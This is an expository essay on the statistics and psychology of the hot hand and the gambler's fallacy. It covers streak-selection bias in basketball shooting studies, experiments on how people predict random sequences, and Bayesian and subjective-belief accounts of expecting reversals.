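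None of this makes a head less likely to follow a head. Gusfield (2018), in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, criticises two *New York Times* articles that suggested it did. One stated that in four flips, only 40.5 per cent of heads are followed by another head. The 16 possible sequences contain 24 heads with a flip after them, and 12 of those flips are heads. The 40.5 per cent comes from averaging the percentages for the 14 sequences that have a head before the last flip. Gusfield compares this to estimating the average number of bathrooms in an American house by taking the midpoint between the average for mansions with more than 30 bathrooms and the average for all other houses, which gives about 17.

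Someone who confuses the two averages could still lose money. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a $5 ticket that depends on four flips of a fair coin. It pays $10 if more than half of the flips after a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no flip follows a head, the coin is flipped four more times. Four sequences win and six lose, so the ticket is worth only $4, even though the bet looks fair.

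### Streaks of three and five

When the streak is a single hit, the bias in a long record is tiny. If a record of n shots contains h hits, the expected share of hits after a hit is (h − 1)/(n − 1). With 50 hits in 100 shots, this is 49/99, or 49.5 per cent. A hit cannot follow itself, so only 49 hits remain among the other 99 shots, just as a card that has been dealt is no longer in the pack.

Longer streaks add a stronger effect because they can overlap. Five heads in a row contain three streaks of three heads, so such streaks tend to cluster in a few sequences. An average that weights every sequence equally then gives too little weight to the flips that follow streaks in those sequences. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35 per cent.

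In the Cornell test, this bias affected both the share of hits after three hits and the share after three misses. For a player with a constant 50 per cent chance, the expected share is below 50 per cent after three hits and above it after three misses. Over 100 shots, the share after hits minus the share after misses is expected to be −8 percentage points. The Cornell players' difference was +4, which is 12 points higher than expected from the coin-like shooting that the researchers had compared them with.

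### Corrected results from five shooting studies

Miller and Sanjurjo then corrected each player's result separately, using the player's number of shots and overall success rate. One woman never made three shots in a row, which left 25 players. The average difference between their success rates after three hits and after three misses rose from 3 to 13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 22. After the correction, 19 players had a higher success rate after three hits, compared with 15 before. For scale, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season had a success rate 12 percentage points higher than the median shooter's.

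They also ran a test that needs no correction. A computer shuffles a player's hits and misses many times and calculates the same difference for each shuffled record. The shuffled records contain the same bias as the real one, so a real difference that is unusually high compared with the shuffled differences is evidence of streaks. The test gave similar results.

Other shooting studies also point to a hot hand after correction.

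| Players | Shots per player | Corrected difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 |
| Cornell players | usually 100 | +13 |
| NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| Former college players | 540 | +7 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | more than 900 | +4 |

The correction matters most for short shooting records. The Olympic players' hit rate was 2 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses, but the expected difference for a player who takes 40 shots with a constant chance of hitting is −20 percentage points.

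The estimates also get smaller as the number of shots per player grows. This may be a coincidence, since the studies used different players and conditions, but it is a reason not to treat the highest estimates as typical. Miller and Sanjurjo think all the estimates are probably too low, because a player can make three shots in a row by luck without being in better form, so the shots that follow streaks come from ordinary periods as well as hot ones.

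### Shooter 109

Ritzwoller and Romano agree that the 1985 test was biased, but they think the corrected data establish much less. They applied eight versions of the shuffling test to the Cornell records, using streaks of one to four shots, and four of the eight were significant at the 5 per cent level. Much of the evidence came from one man, listed as Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18 and made 16 in a row. After they corrected for testing 26 players, only his record consistently differed from chance. Without him, only one of the eight tests was significant.

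His corrected difference was 56 points, and leaving him out lowers the average from about 13 points to about 11. This changes the statistical significance more than the estimate. The other players' results still suggest a hot hand, but they vary too much to rule out coin-like shooting with much confidence.

The experiment was also too small to find a hot hand of a plausible size. Ritzwoller and Romano suppose that half the players always have a 50 per cent chance of making each shot. For the other half, that chance rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits in a row and falls by the same amount after three misses in a row. They chose 3.8 points, which they consider generous, because it is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA players' success rates. By their formula, a test using the 2,515 shots at Cornell would detect this much streakiness only about a quarter of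 the time. A study would need about 17,000 shots to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

The lack of a significant result in 1985 would therefore have been weak evidence against the hot hand even without the bias. A power calculation of the kind Tversky and Kahneman recommended in 1971 would have shown this.

Ritzwoller and Romano found that none of the four shooting experiments they examined had enough statistical power to detect the effect they hypothesized after streaks of three, so the data cannot show whether the typical hot hand is large or small. The data do show that some players are streaky some of the time, and Shooter 109 is the clearest example.

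### Whether fans exaggerate the hot hand

If the hot hand exists, believing in it is not a mistake, but people could still overestimate its strength. A post on Gelman's blog, *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), argues that two of the three original findings survive "at some level". Fans seem to overestimate the hot hand, and people see streaks of form in random sequences.

The fans' answers are hard to compare with the shooting data. They expected a gap of 19 percentage points between shots after a single hit and shots after a single miss, while the corrected figure of 13 percentage points is for streaks of three. A single hit is weaker evidence of a player's form than three in a row, so the true gap after one hit should be smaller, which suggests that the fans overestimated it. But they were answering a question about an imaginary player, and Ritzwoller and Romano think the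 question's wording may have encouraged them to expect a difference.

The Cornell players also bet on their own shots and on each other's. Before each shot, the shooter and an observer each chose between a high bet, which won five cents on a hit and lost four on a miss, and a low bet, which won two cents or lost one. The original researchers concluded that the bets did not predict the shots. Miller and Sanjurjo combined the data from all the bettors and found that the hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher after a high bet than after a low one. In their own experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much they thought each one's shooting improved after three hits in a row. The rankings correlated at 0.60 with the teammates' actual improvement, though the players had not watched the shooting.

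These results show that players know something about each other's form, but a ranking or a choice between two bets does not measure how much improvement they expect. Ritzwoller and Romano propose asking observers for the probability of a hit before every shot and paying them for accuracy. Until someone does this with enough shots, it will remain unclear whether people overestimate the hot hand and by how much.

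### Remembering proportions from short sequences

The error in the basketball test may also help explain the gambler's fallacy. In *How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo model a person who watches many random sequences. The person notes how often a success followed a recent success in each sequence, then adjusts their beliefs with too little regard for the number of cases behind that proportion.

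A person who completely ignored the number of cases would take the same average as in the table of three flips. After many sequences of three flips, this person would believe that a head follows a head 42 per cent of the time. Sequences of ten flips would give 44.5 per cent, and sequences of a hundred 49.5 per cent. Watching more sequences of the same length would only make the person surer of the wrong figure. Someone who gave every flip equal weight would get 50 per cent.

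In this model, insensitivity to sample size causes the gambler's fallacy, so the two errors need not both come from representativeness. The model also explains why the fallacy might persist despite a lifetime of experience, whereas Rabin's urn model assumes the false belief from the start.

### HHHH and HHHT in twenty flips

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren had already proposed in 2009 that limited experience could produce the fallacy, because some patterns are more likely than others to be missing from a short sequence. The next four flips of a fair coin are as likely to be HHHH as HHHT, with a probability of 1/16 each. But in 20 flips, HHHH does not appear 52 per cent of the time, compared with only 25 per cent for HHHT.

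To see why, suppose the last three flips were heads. Someone waiting for HHHT who flips another head still has three in a row and needs only one tail, but someone waiting for HHHH who flips a tail has to start over. Counting from the first flip, the average wait is 30 flips for HHHH and 16 for HHHT.

HHHH and HHHT each appear about 1.06 times on average in 20 flips. Occurrences of HHHH can overlap, so six heads in a row contain it three times, and these clusters offset the many sequences in which it never appears. Occurrences of HHHT cannot overlap, so they are spread more evenly. Reimers (2017), in *Randomness in binary sequences*, simulated sequences of 100 flips and found that HHHT appeared between three and nine times in 95 per cent of them, while HHHH did so in only 67 per cent.

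Reimers points out that this clustering also explains the bias in the basketball test. His example is a grocer who always gives a customer four apples and, at random, either no oranges or eight. Over many days the customer gets equal numbers of apples and oranges, but the daily share of apples is either 100 or 33 per cent, an average of 67. Repeated outcomes come in bunches like the oranges, so they make up a smaller share of the average sequence than of all the flips combined.

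Hahn and Warren suggest that people can hold only about four outcomes in mind at once. This window moves along a sequence one outcome at a time. People will have encountered HHHT in more sequences than HHHH. If they remember which patterns each sequence contained, but not how often, a tail will seem the more familiar continuation after three heads.

A person with this experience could make a sound bet that resembles the gambler's fallacy, because HHHT is more likely than HHHH to appear at least once in the next 20 flips. The fallacy is to keep preferring HHHT after three heads have appeared, when the next flip is equally likely to complete either pattern.

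### Two hundred outcomes in chunks

In *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017) tested this theory with 118 students and staff at the University of Manchester. Participants first made up 200 coin tosses and rated how likely ten other sequences were to have come from a fair coin. They then watched 200 random outcomes on a screen, one at a time, and repeated both tasks with new sequences to rate.

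Everyone saw the same 200 outcomes in the same order, but with different numbers of breaks, each lasting about a second. One group saw them in two chunks of 100, another in 20 chunks of 10 and the third in 40 chunks of 5. If a person's window of attention restarts after each break, shorter chunks give them fewer chances to see a streak. A window of four outcomes has 194 possible positions in two chunks of 100, but only 80 in 40 chunks of 5.

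Before watching the outcomes, participants switched between heads and tails about 60 per cent of the time. Their streaks of three ended at the next toss about twice as often as they continued. In random tosses, the two would be equally common. The table shows how many streaks continued for every 100 that ended.

| Outcomes shown in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chunks of 100 | 42 | 77 |
| 40 chunks of 5 | 40 | 45 |

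The groups that saw chunks of 100 and 10 also switched less often after watching, and the group with chunks of 100 changed the most. The group with chunks of 5 did not change significantly. In the rating task, participants at first rated sequences with about 60 per cent switches as most random. The groups with longer chunks then moved closer to 50 per cent, and the group with chunks of 5 again changed less.

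All the participants received the same instructions and practice, so neither can explain why the chunks of 100 had more effect than the chunks of 5. With about 39 people in each group, however, the statistical evidence for differences between groups was only moderate, and the experiment did not test how long the change lasted.

Participants also answered questions about a coin that had just landed heads five times in a row. Eighty per cent would have bet on tails, but only 27 of the 118 thought tails was more likely. Those 27 had switched between heads and tails no more often in their made-up sequences than the others. Farmer and colleagues conclude that switching too often when inventing coin tosses is not good evidence that someone believes in the gambler's fallacy.

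### Objections to the explanations from experience

Both accounts depend on what people remember. Reimers notes that someone who counted every appearance of HHHH and HHHT would find them equally common. Hahn and Warren's explanation requires people to remember only whether a pattern appeared in each sequence, while Miller and Sanjurjo's requires them to remember proportions and neglect the number of cases behind them. Neither assumption is implausible, given how people treated sample size in the hospital and urn problems, but the Manchester experiment did not measure what participants remembered.

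The explanation also assumes that people's window of attention slides along the sequence. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that if people instead divided a sequence into separate blocks of four, HHHH and HHHT would be equally likely in every block, and the difference in experience would disappear. People may not divide sequences into equal blocks, however. Reimers cites a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Nick Chater that someone who sees six heads in a row may remember one long streak instead of three overlapping cases of HHHH. That would also make HHHH seem rarer, but because of how people group outcomes, not because they remember only whether a pattern appeared.

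A simpler kind of learning could also explain the Manchester results. A break after every fifth outcome cut many long streaks short, but participants who saw chunks of 100 could watch them without interruption. These participants may just have learned that streaks are longer than they had thought, and included longer ones when they next invented a sequence. They would not have needed to compare HHHH with HHHT or remember which patterns were missing.

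Miller and Sanjurjo's model has trouble explaining what people expect after very long streaks in short sequences. In a sequence of ten flips, only one flip can follow a streak of nine heads, and it is a head half the time. The bias therefore disappears, and people who had learned only from sequences of ten would have no reason to expect a tail after nine heads. Yet when Benjamin and colleagues asked Berkeley students about sets of ten flips, the students expected a tail more strongly after nine heads than after one. The students might have been generalising from shorter streaks or longer sequences, but Miller and Sanjurjo would then need to specify which experiences people draw on.

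## Guessing the next outcome and stating its probability

Most participants in Farmer and colleagues' Manchester experiment would have bet on tails after five heads in a row, but fewer than a quarter thought tails was more likely. The gambler's fallacy may therefore be more a habit in how people choose than a false belief.

Researchers cannot tell from a guess, or from a bet at roulette, how strongly someone holds a belief or whether they hold it at all, so they also have to ask for probabilities.

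### A cage with fifty red balls and fifty blue

*Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) compared the two kinds of answer in six experiments with 1,351 American online workers. Each participant saw 18 sequences of eight outcomes and predicted the ninth. Participants chose an outcome in three experiments and gave a percentage in the other three. Six sequences ended in streaks of two to seven identical outcomes. In the other 12, the last outcome differed from the one before it.

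The outcomes came from one of three sources: a mechanical bingo cage that returned each ball before drawing the next, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell each quarter, or a company's share price. Some participants knew nothing about how often each outcome occurred, some knew that the rate was fixed at 50 per cent, and some knew that it was equally likely to be 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

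In most conditions, people expected streaks to continue, and expected it more strongly as the streak grew. This is reasonable when the rate is uncertain. Suppose the balls in a cage are equally likely to be 25, 50 or 75 per cent red, and the cage produces one blue ball and then seven reds. The cage is then very probably 75 per cent red, and the chance of another red is 72 per cent. The average ratings for the cage and the share price levelled off at about 75 per cent after long streaks. The average ratings for the analyst went higher, although no analyst in the experiment could have a rate above 75 per cent.

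The exception was the cage that held 50 red and 50 blue balls. Participants' average rating for a repeat was below 50 per cent at every streak length, and only 20 to 30 per cent of those asked to guess chose a repeat. When the analyst or the share price had the same fixed rate, the average ratings rose above 50 per cent for streaks of four or more, and about half of the guesses after long streaks were for a repeat.

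Rao and Hastie then counted a rating above 50 per cent as a guess that the streak would continue and one below 50 per cent as a guess that it would end. The table shows how many percentage points less often people predicted that the streak would continue when they guessed than when they gave ratings.

| What participants knew about the rate | Bingo cage | Analyst | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
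| Nothing | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Fixed at 50% | 11 | 23 | 17 |
| 25, 50 or 75%, equally likely | 26 | 37 | 19 |

Guesses leaned further towards a reversal than ratings did in all nine conditions, including those where the ratings favoured a repeat, which suggests a habit of choice. But for the cage with 50 balls of each colour, the gap was only 11 points, one of the two smallest in the table. Between 20 and 30 per cent of people guessed a repeat there, so the converted ratings put a repeat at only 31 to 41 per cent. The ratings therefore leaned towards a reversal too, which habit alone does not explain. The comparison is weakened because the guesses and the ratings came from separately recruited groups, who may have differed.

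Participants' own explanations also suggest that belief plays a part. Among those who saw the cage with 50 balls of each colour, 18 per cent of the raters and 30 per cent of the guessers wrote that they expected the outcomes to balance. People are sometimes wrong about why they gave an answer, but nobody had suggested this reason to them.

Expecting a reversal appears to depend on learning and deliberation rather than reflex. Rao and Hastie cite studies in which very young children usually expect streaks to continue. The gambler's fallacy appears in primary school and is most common among college students. People also take longer to predict a reversal than a repeat, and predict fewer reversals when they are short of time or have something else to think about. Rao and Hastie suspect that school mathematics is partly responsible for the fallacy, because lessons use coins, dice and jars of marbles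 to teach that a random sample represents its population.

### Three analyses of the same data

Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, argued that earlier research could not settle the matter because it had either asked for guesses instead of probabilities or used sequences that were not truly independent. For example, four of Rao and Hastie's 18 sequences ended in a streak of four or more, whereas a fair device would produce about two such endings.

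Xiang and colleagues ran five experiments, each with 150 online workers who each saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. People's guesses showed a clear gambler's fallacy, but the probabilities they stated for truly independent sequences did not. Nor did the guesses match sampling from the stated probabilities, in which someone who put the chance of red at 45 per cent would guess red 45 per cent of the time. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the fallacy arises when people make a decision, not when they reason about probability. If so, theories such as Rabin's, which explain the fallacy by a false belief about chance, would need replacing.

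Two reanalyses in 2026 found the fallacy in the stated probabilities as well. In *Replication Report*, Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) first reproduced all the main results, so the disagreement does not come from a calculation error. They then ran a simpler test of whether the colour of the last ball alone affected the probability people gave for the next one. It did, in the direction of the gambler's fallacy. People also expected a reversal more strongly as the streak grew longer. Both results held for guesses and for probabilities, although the two kinds of answer still differed.

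The choice of test matters because long streaks are rare in random sequences. Of 18 such sequences, about nine end in a streak of one, and only about one ends in a streak of five or more. An analysis of long streaks can therefore use only a few of them, while a comparison of what people expect after a red ball and after a blue one can use all 18.

Whether a study finds the gambler's fallacy can also depend on the test used. Rao and Hastie's average ratings for the cage with 50 balls of each colour stayed below 50 per cent but neither rose nor fell consistently as streaks grew longer. These ratings show the fallacy when compared with 50 per cent, but not when tested for a trend.

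The other reanalysis, a preprint titled *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* (2026), also reports strong evidence of the fallacy in stated probabilities, and disputes that these are disconnected from guesses. Two models, one based on representativeness and the other on Rabin and Vayanos's theory, accounted for both the guesses and the stated probabilities reasonably well. An earlier version adds that not every participant showed the fallacy, and that evidence for it appeared even with methods the same as or very similar to the original ones.

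The preprint also recommends choosing sequences by stratified random sampling. Researchers divide the possible sequences into groups, for example by the length of the final streak, and draw a set number at random from each. Every participant then sees a representative mixture, and no one gets an unusual set by chance.

The reanalyses agree with Benjamin and colleagues' findings at Berkeley, where many students always gave 50 per cent but the average stated probability of a reversal was higher than that.

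People's guesses can favour a reversal much more strongly than their average stated probability does. Suppose half of a group always put the chance of a repeat at 50 per cent and the other half always put it at 40, for an average of 45 per cent. If the first half, forced to choose, guess a reversal 60 per cent of the time, and the second half always guess the likelier outcome, 80 per cent of all guesses will be reversals. Sampling from the stated probabilities would produce only 55 per cent. A large gap between guesses and stated probabilities therefore does not prove that the guesses are unrelated to beliefs.

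Some people do believe that chance corrects itself, so the gambler's fallacy no longer appears to be limited to choices. People's guesses about the next outcome exaggerate how common and how strong this belief is. There is strong evidence that the probabilities people state are biased toward the fallacy, but the bias may still be small.

### Steady, switchy and sticky processes

Expecting a reversal is a mistake if the outcomes are independent and the person has good reason to know it. But people often don't know how a process works. Dorst (2024) argues in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* that a perfectly rational person with this uncertainty would tend to expect reversals. Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, was also one of the three researchers who conducted the study of 750 people.

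His example is a parking space that either a Prius or a Jeep occupies each morning. Each car gets the space half the time in the long run, but three kinds of process could produce that result. The process may be steady, like a coin toss, with a 50 per cent chance for each car every day. It may be switchy, like cards dealt without replacement, so that after a few mornings with the Prius, the Jeep is more likely the next day. Or it may be sticky, like a basketball player with a hot hand, so that after a few mornings with the Prius, the Prius is more likely again.

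A person who is unsure which it is should average the three forecasts, giving each a weight equal to its probability. Suppose the Prius has won several days in a row. The person gives a probability of 0.3 to a switchy process, in which the streak has a 40 per cent chance of continuing, 0.6 to a steady one and 0.1 to a sticky one, in which the chance is 60 per cent. The chance that the streak continues is then

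0.3 × 40% + 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 48%.

This person thinks the process is probably steady but still expects a reversal slightly more than a repeat. If the probabilities of switchy and sticky were swapped, the answer would be 52 per cent. Whether the person expects a reversal or a repeat depends on whether they think switchy or sticky is more likely.

Dorst shows that someone who starts out thinking a process is equally likely to be switchy or sticky will, on average, come to favour switchy if the process is in fact steady, because steady outcomes look more like switchy ones than sticky ones. A switchy process tends to end its own streaks, so it spends little time in the long streaks where its odds are furthest from even. A sticky process prolongs its streaks, so it spends more time in long ones.

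As a simple example, suppose each of the three processes has a 50 per cent chance of switching after a streak of one. After a longer streak, the chance is 70 per cent for the switchy process, 50 per cent for the steady one and 30 per cent for the sticky one. The table shows how much their long-run results would differ.

| Process | Average length of a streak | Share of outcomes that switch |
|---|---|---|
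| Switchy | 1.7 | 58% |
| Steady | 2 | 50% |
| Sticky | 2.7 | 37.5% |

The steady process is about 8 points from the switchy one but 12.5 from the sticky one. Someone who watches the steady process will usually see a record that makes the sticky process look unlikely but leaves the switchy one plausible.

In a later summary of the paper, Dorst reports simulations of people who start with a probability of 50 per cent for steady and 25 per cent each for switchy and sticky. After ten outcomes, their average probabilities are about 70 per cent for steady, 20 for switchy and 9 for sticky. With the odds in the table, such a person would put the chance of a switch after a streak of two at about 52 per cent. After 50 outcomes, the averages are 83, 14 and 3 per cent, and the average probability of a switch is 51.4 per cent. With enough data, the lean towards expecting a switch would disappear, unless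 the person can remember only a limited number of outcomes.

The theory also predicts that people will expect a long streak to continue, because the streak is evidence that the process is sticky. Rabin and Vayanos's model predicts this too, but it assumes that people wrongly expect good luck to make bad luck more likely. Dorst's learner doesn't make this mistake and allows from the start that the outcomes may be independent.

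Dorst's learners also lean towards a reversal more often in their guesses than in their probabilities, because a lean of one or two points is enough to decide a guess. A lean that small would be hard to detect in ratings. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, a lean of 1.4 points would reach statistical significance in only about 40 per cent of studies with 150 people.

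### Whether the starting beliefs do the work

One could reply that the learner expects reversals only because Dorst gave them the wrong starting beliefs. They start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the process is either switchy or sticky, but the simulations show them only steady processes. If a quarter of the processes were switchy and a quarter sticky, the learner's forecasts would be right on average. When they put the chance of a switch at 52 per cent, for example, a switch would follow 52 per cent of the time. The forecasts look biased only when someone picks out the steady cases afterwards.

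This supports Dorst's claim that the learner is rational, but it also shows how much the result depends on the starting beliefs. Suppose a person begins 98 per cent sure that a coin is steady and gives switchy and sticky 1 per cent each. If the coin is steady, the person's probabilities for switchy and sticky will afterwards add up to no more than 2 per cent on average. With the odds in the table, the average lean towards a switch could then be at most 0.4 percentage points.

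The result also depends on which switchy and sticky processes the person considers. In Dorst's versions, the odds move further from even as a streak grows. If the odds depended only on the last outcome, with a 60 per cent chance of a switch in one process and 40 per cent in the other, outcomes from a steady process would tend to fit both equally well, and the person would have no tendency to favour the switchy one. Dorst's versions are plausible where something runs out or builds up, but a rational person could also consider others.

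Dorst defends the starting beliefs by pointing out that few everyday processes are independent. The weather and people's moods are not. Even gambling devices are less regular than they seem, since slot machines can change their odds, some roulette wheels have slight biases, and a coin tends to land on the side that faced up before the flip. These are good reasons not to be certain of independence, but poor reasons to expect a reversal. A biased wheel favours the numbers that have come up often, and a coin whose next flip starts from the side it landed on is slightly more likely to repeat. Someone who knew these facts should give sticky more weight than switchy.

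Rao and Hastie's experiments are a harder test of the idea that uncertainty about the process causes the gambler's fallacy. If it does, people should show the fallacy least where they understand the process best, but participants favoured reversals most with the cage that held 50 balls of each colour. Participants could not begin until they had correctly answered questions about the procedure, and Rao and Hastie took special care to check that they understood the machine put each ball back. This rules out the most obvious way a cage could favour reversals, which is for each draw to leave fewer balls of the drawn colour. Even so, 54 per cent of the raters gave lower probabilities of a repeat as streaks grew longer, compared with 20 per cent when participants did not know the mixture of colours.

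Dorst's theory fits part of this contrast. When the mixture is unknown, a streak of red is evidence that the cage contains more red balls than blue. If every mixture is equally likely at first, seven reds and one blue make the chance of another red about 80 per cent. This evidence could easily outweigh a small lean towards expecting a reversal, but it disappears when the mixture is fixed at 50–50. The theory does not explain why people would still think a cage might be switchy after learning that every ball is put back after it is drawn.

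Dorst argues that in such cases, people who expect a reversal either do not know that the outcomes are independent or do not use that knowledge when forming their expectations. He therefore uses "gambler's fallacy" for the tendency itself, without implying that it is a mistake. But someone who knows that the machine replaces every ball and does not use that knowledge makes what Kahneman and Tversky called an error of application, like the squash players who accepted the rule about sample size but had not thought to apply it. Dorst has shown that expecting a reversal can be rational when the process is obscure, but not that it is rational for a coin, a roulette wheel or a cage whose workings people have just had explained to them.

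### A definition without a known process

Loan officers and share traders don't know the true odds of the outcomes they predict, so it can be hard to say whether they have the gambler's fallacy. *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy* (Noor and Payró, 2026) defines the underlying belief without assuming that anyone knows the process that produces the outcomes. This belief in mean reversion is the expectation that the next outcome will bring the overall proportion closer to some benchmark. The benchmark is whatever the person has in mind, and an observer infers it from the person's forecasts.

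A person's forecast can depend on the number of tosses as well as the proportion of heads so far. Someone might predict whichever outcome would bring the share of heads closer to a benchmark of 63.5 per cent. HHT and HHHHTT are both two thirds heads. After HHT, a head would make the share 75 per cent and a tail would make it 50 per cent, so this person would predict a head. After HHHHTT, a head would make it 71 per cent and a tail would make it 57 per cent, so the same rule would lead them to predict a tail.

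Noor and Payró therefore use the midpoint between the two possible shares. If a record of t tosses contains h heads, the midpoint is

(h + 1/2) / (t + 1).

This gives a midpoint of 62.5 per cent for HHT and 64.3 per cent for HHHHTT. A person should expect a head if their benchmark is above the midpoint and a tail if it is below. So if someone believes in mean reversion, every record that leads them to expect a head must have a lower midpoint than every record that leads them to expect a tail.

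An observer can check this from the person's stated probabilities alone. Noor and Payró prove that if the condition holds, along with some technical ones, some benchmark fits all of the person's forecasts. Under a stricter version of the condition, exactly one benchmark fits. The stricter version also implies the gambler's fallacy in the usual sense, because the person will expect any streak to end once it is long enough.

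When the benchmark is one half, the rule is to expect whichever outcome has occurred less often. After HHHHTH, someone following the rule expects a tail, even though the record ends in only one head. After TTTTTHH, they expect another head because tails are still ahead, whereas someone who looked only at the last few tosses would expect a tail. The test that van den Berg and colleagues applied to the last ball does not distinguish a belief based on the whole record from one based on the last few tosses, because a head at the end also makes it more likely that heads are ahead.

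The definition applies whether or not the belief is mistaken. Noor and Payró point out that a person may expect a correction because of information that the observer lacks. A trader might have good reason to think a share price will return to some level, and economists can study that expectation without deciding whether the trader is right.

Not everyone who expects reversals believes in mean reversion. Dorst's learner expects short streaks to end and long ones to continue, which is incompatible with the stricter condition. The same is true of participants in Rao and Hastie's experiments who came to expect long runs to continue, whether of rises or falls. Their benchmark moved with the evidence rather than staying fixed. The average ratings for the cage with 50 balls of each colour fit the definition best, since they favoured a reversal even after seven identical outcomes. But this is weak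 evidence against Dorst's prediction about long streaks, because some earlier studies found that people began to expect continuation only after more than ten identical outcomes.

### Lucky guessers

People who know that a device is fair do not always expect a reversal. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments in which more than 12,000 people were asked to predict five tosses of a fair coin. Two experiments used real coins and three used virtual ones. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so chance alone decided who did well. Out of a thousand people, about 31 would get all five tosses right and another 31 would get all five wrong.

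The participants then estimated how many of 20 further tosses they would predict correctly. The right answer is ten, whatever had happened before. If they had thought that luck evens out, lucky participants would have given lower estimates than unlucky ones, but they gave higher ones. Each extra correct prediction raised the estimate by 0.7 to 1.2 tosses, depending on the experiment. Lucky people usually expected only slightly more than ten, while unlucky people's estimates were further below ten, especially with a virtual coin, which they may have distrusted.

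Their luck also affected their bets. In three experiments, participants chose how many of the next five tosses they would have to predict correctly to win a prize. In the two experiments with cash prizes, the prize doubled with each step, from 25 cents for a target of zero to 8 dollars for a target of five. The best target was three, which paid 2 dollars half the time and so was worth a dollar on average. People who had been luckier chose higher targets. Those who knew more about probability were less optimistic overall, but their recent luck affected them just as much.

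These people were forecasting their own success, whereas Rao and Hastie's participants were forecasting the next ball. Someone can believe both that tails is due and that they are on a winning run, as some of the roulette players in Reno may have. Roberts and colleagues found a stronger effect in people who changed their predictions more often. They suggest that switching between heads and tails makes it easier to see a connection between one's choices and the results.

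### One record from three sources

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 records of successes and failures, each with eight outcomes. One group read that the records were an AI model's predictions of share prices, another that they were a person's predictions, and a third that they were dice rolls that did or did not exceed a fixed but unknown number. Participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The analysis excluded the fastest and slowest 5 per cent of participants.

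Herold and colleagues compared pairs of records to separate the effect of the number of successes from the effect of their order. To change the number, they swapped successes and failures. To change only the order, they reversed the record, so that a streak at the end moved to the beginning. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of people who expected a success.

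| Supposed source | Mostly successes instead of mostly failures | Successes late instead of early |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | +30 | −14 |
| AI model | +56 | about 0 |
| Person | +61 | about 0 |

With dice, people made both inferences that Rabin's theory describes. They took a high number of successes as a sign that success was likely, which is sensible when the target number is unknown. But for the same number of successes, they were less willing to count on another if the successes had come recently. With the AI model and the person, they relied more on the overall record and, on average, did not react to its order. The difference between the AI model and the person was small, and it was significant in only one of the two statistical tests that Herold and colleagues used.

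People's reaction to the order of dice results is also hard to explain by mean reversion alone. A record and its reversal contain the same number of successes, so they have the same midpoint under Noor and Payró's definition. Someone who cared only about restoring the balance should make the same forecast after both. But people were guessing the next outcome, and someone who thought the chances were even could have used the latest streak to choose a guess.
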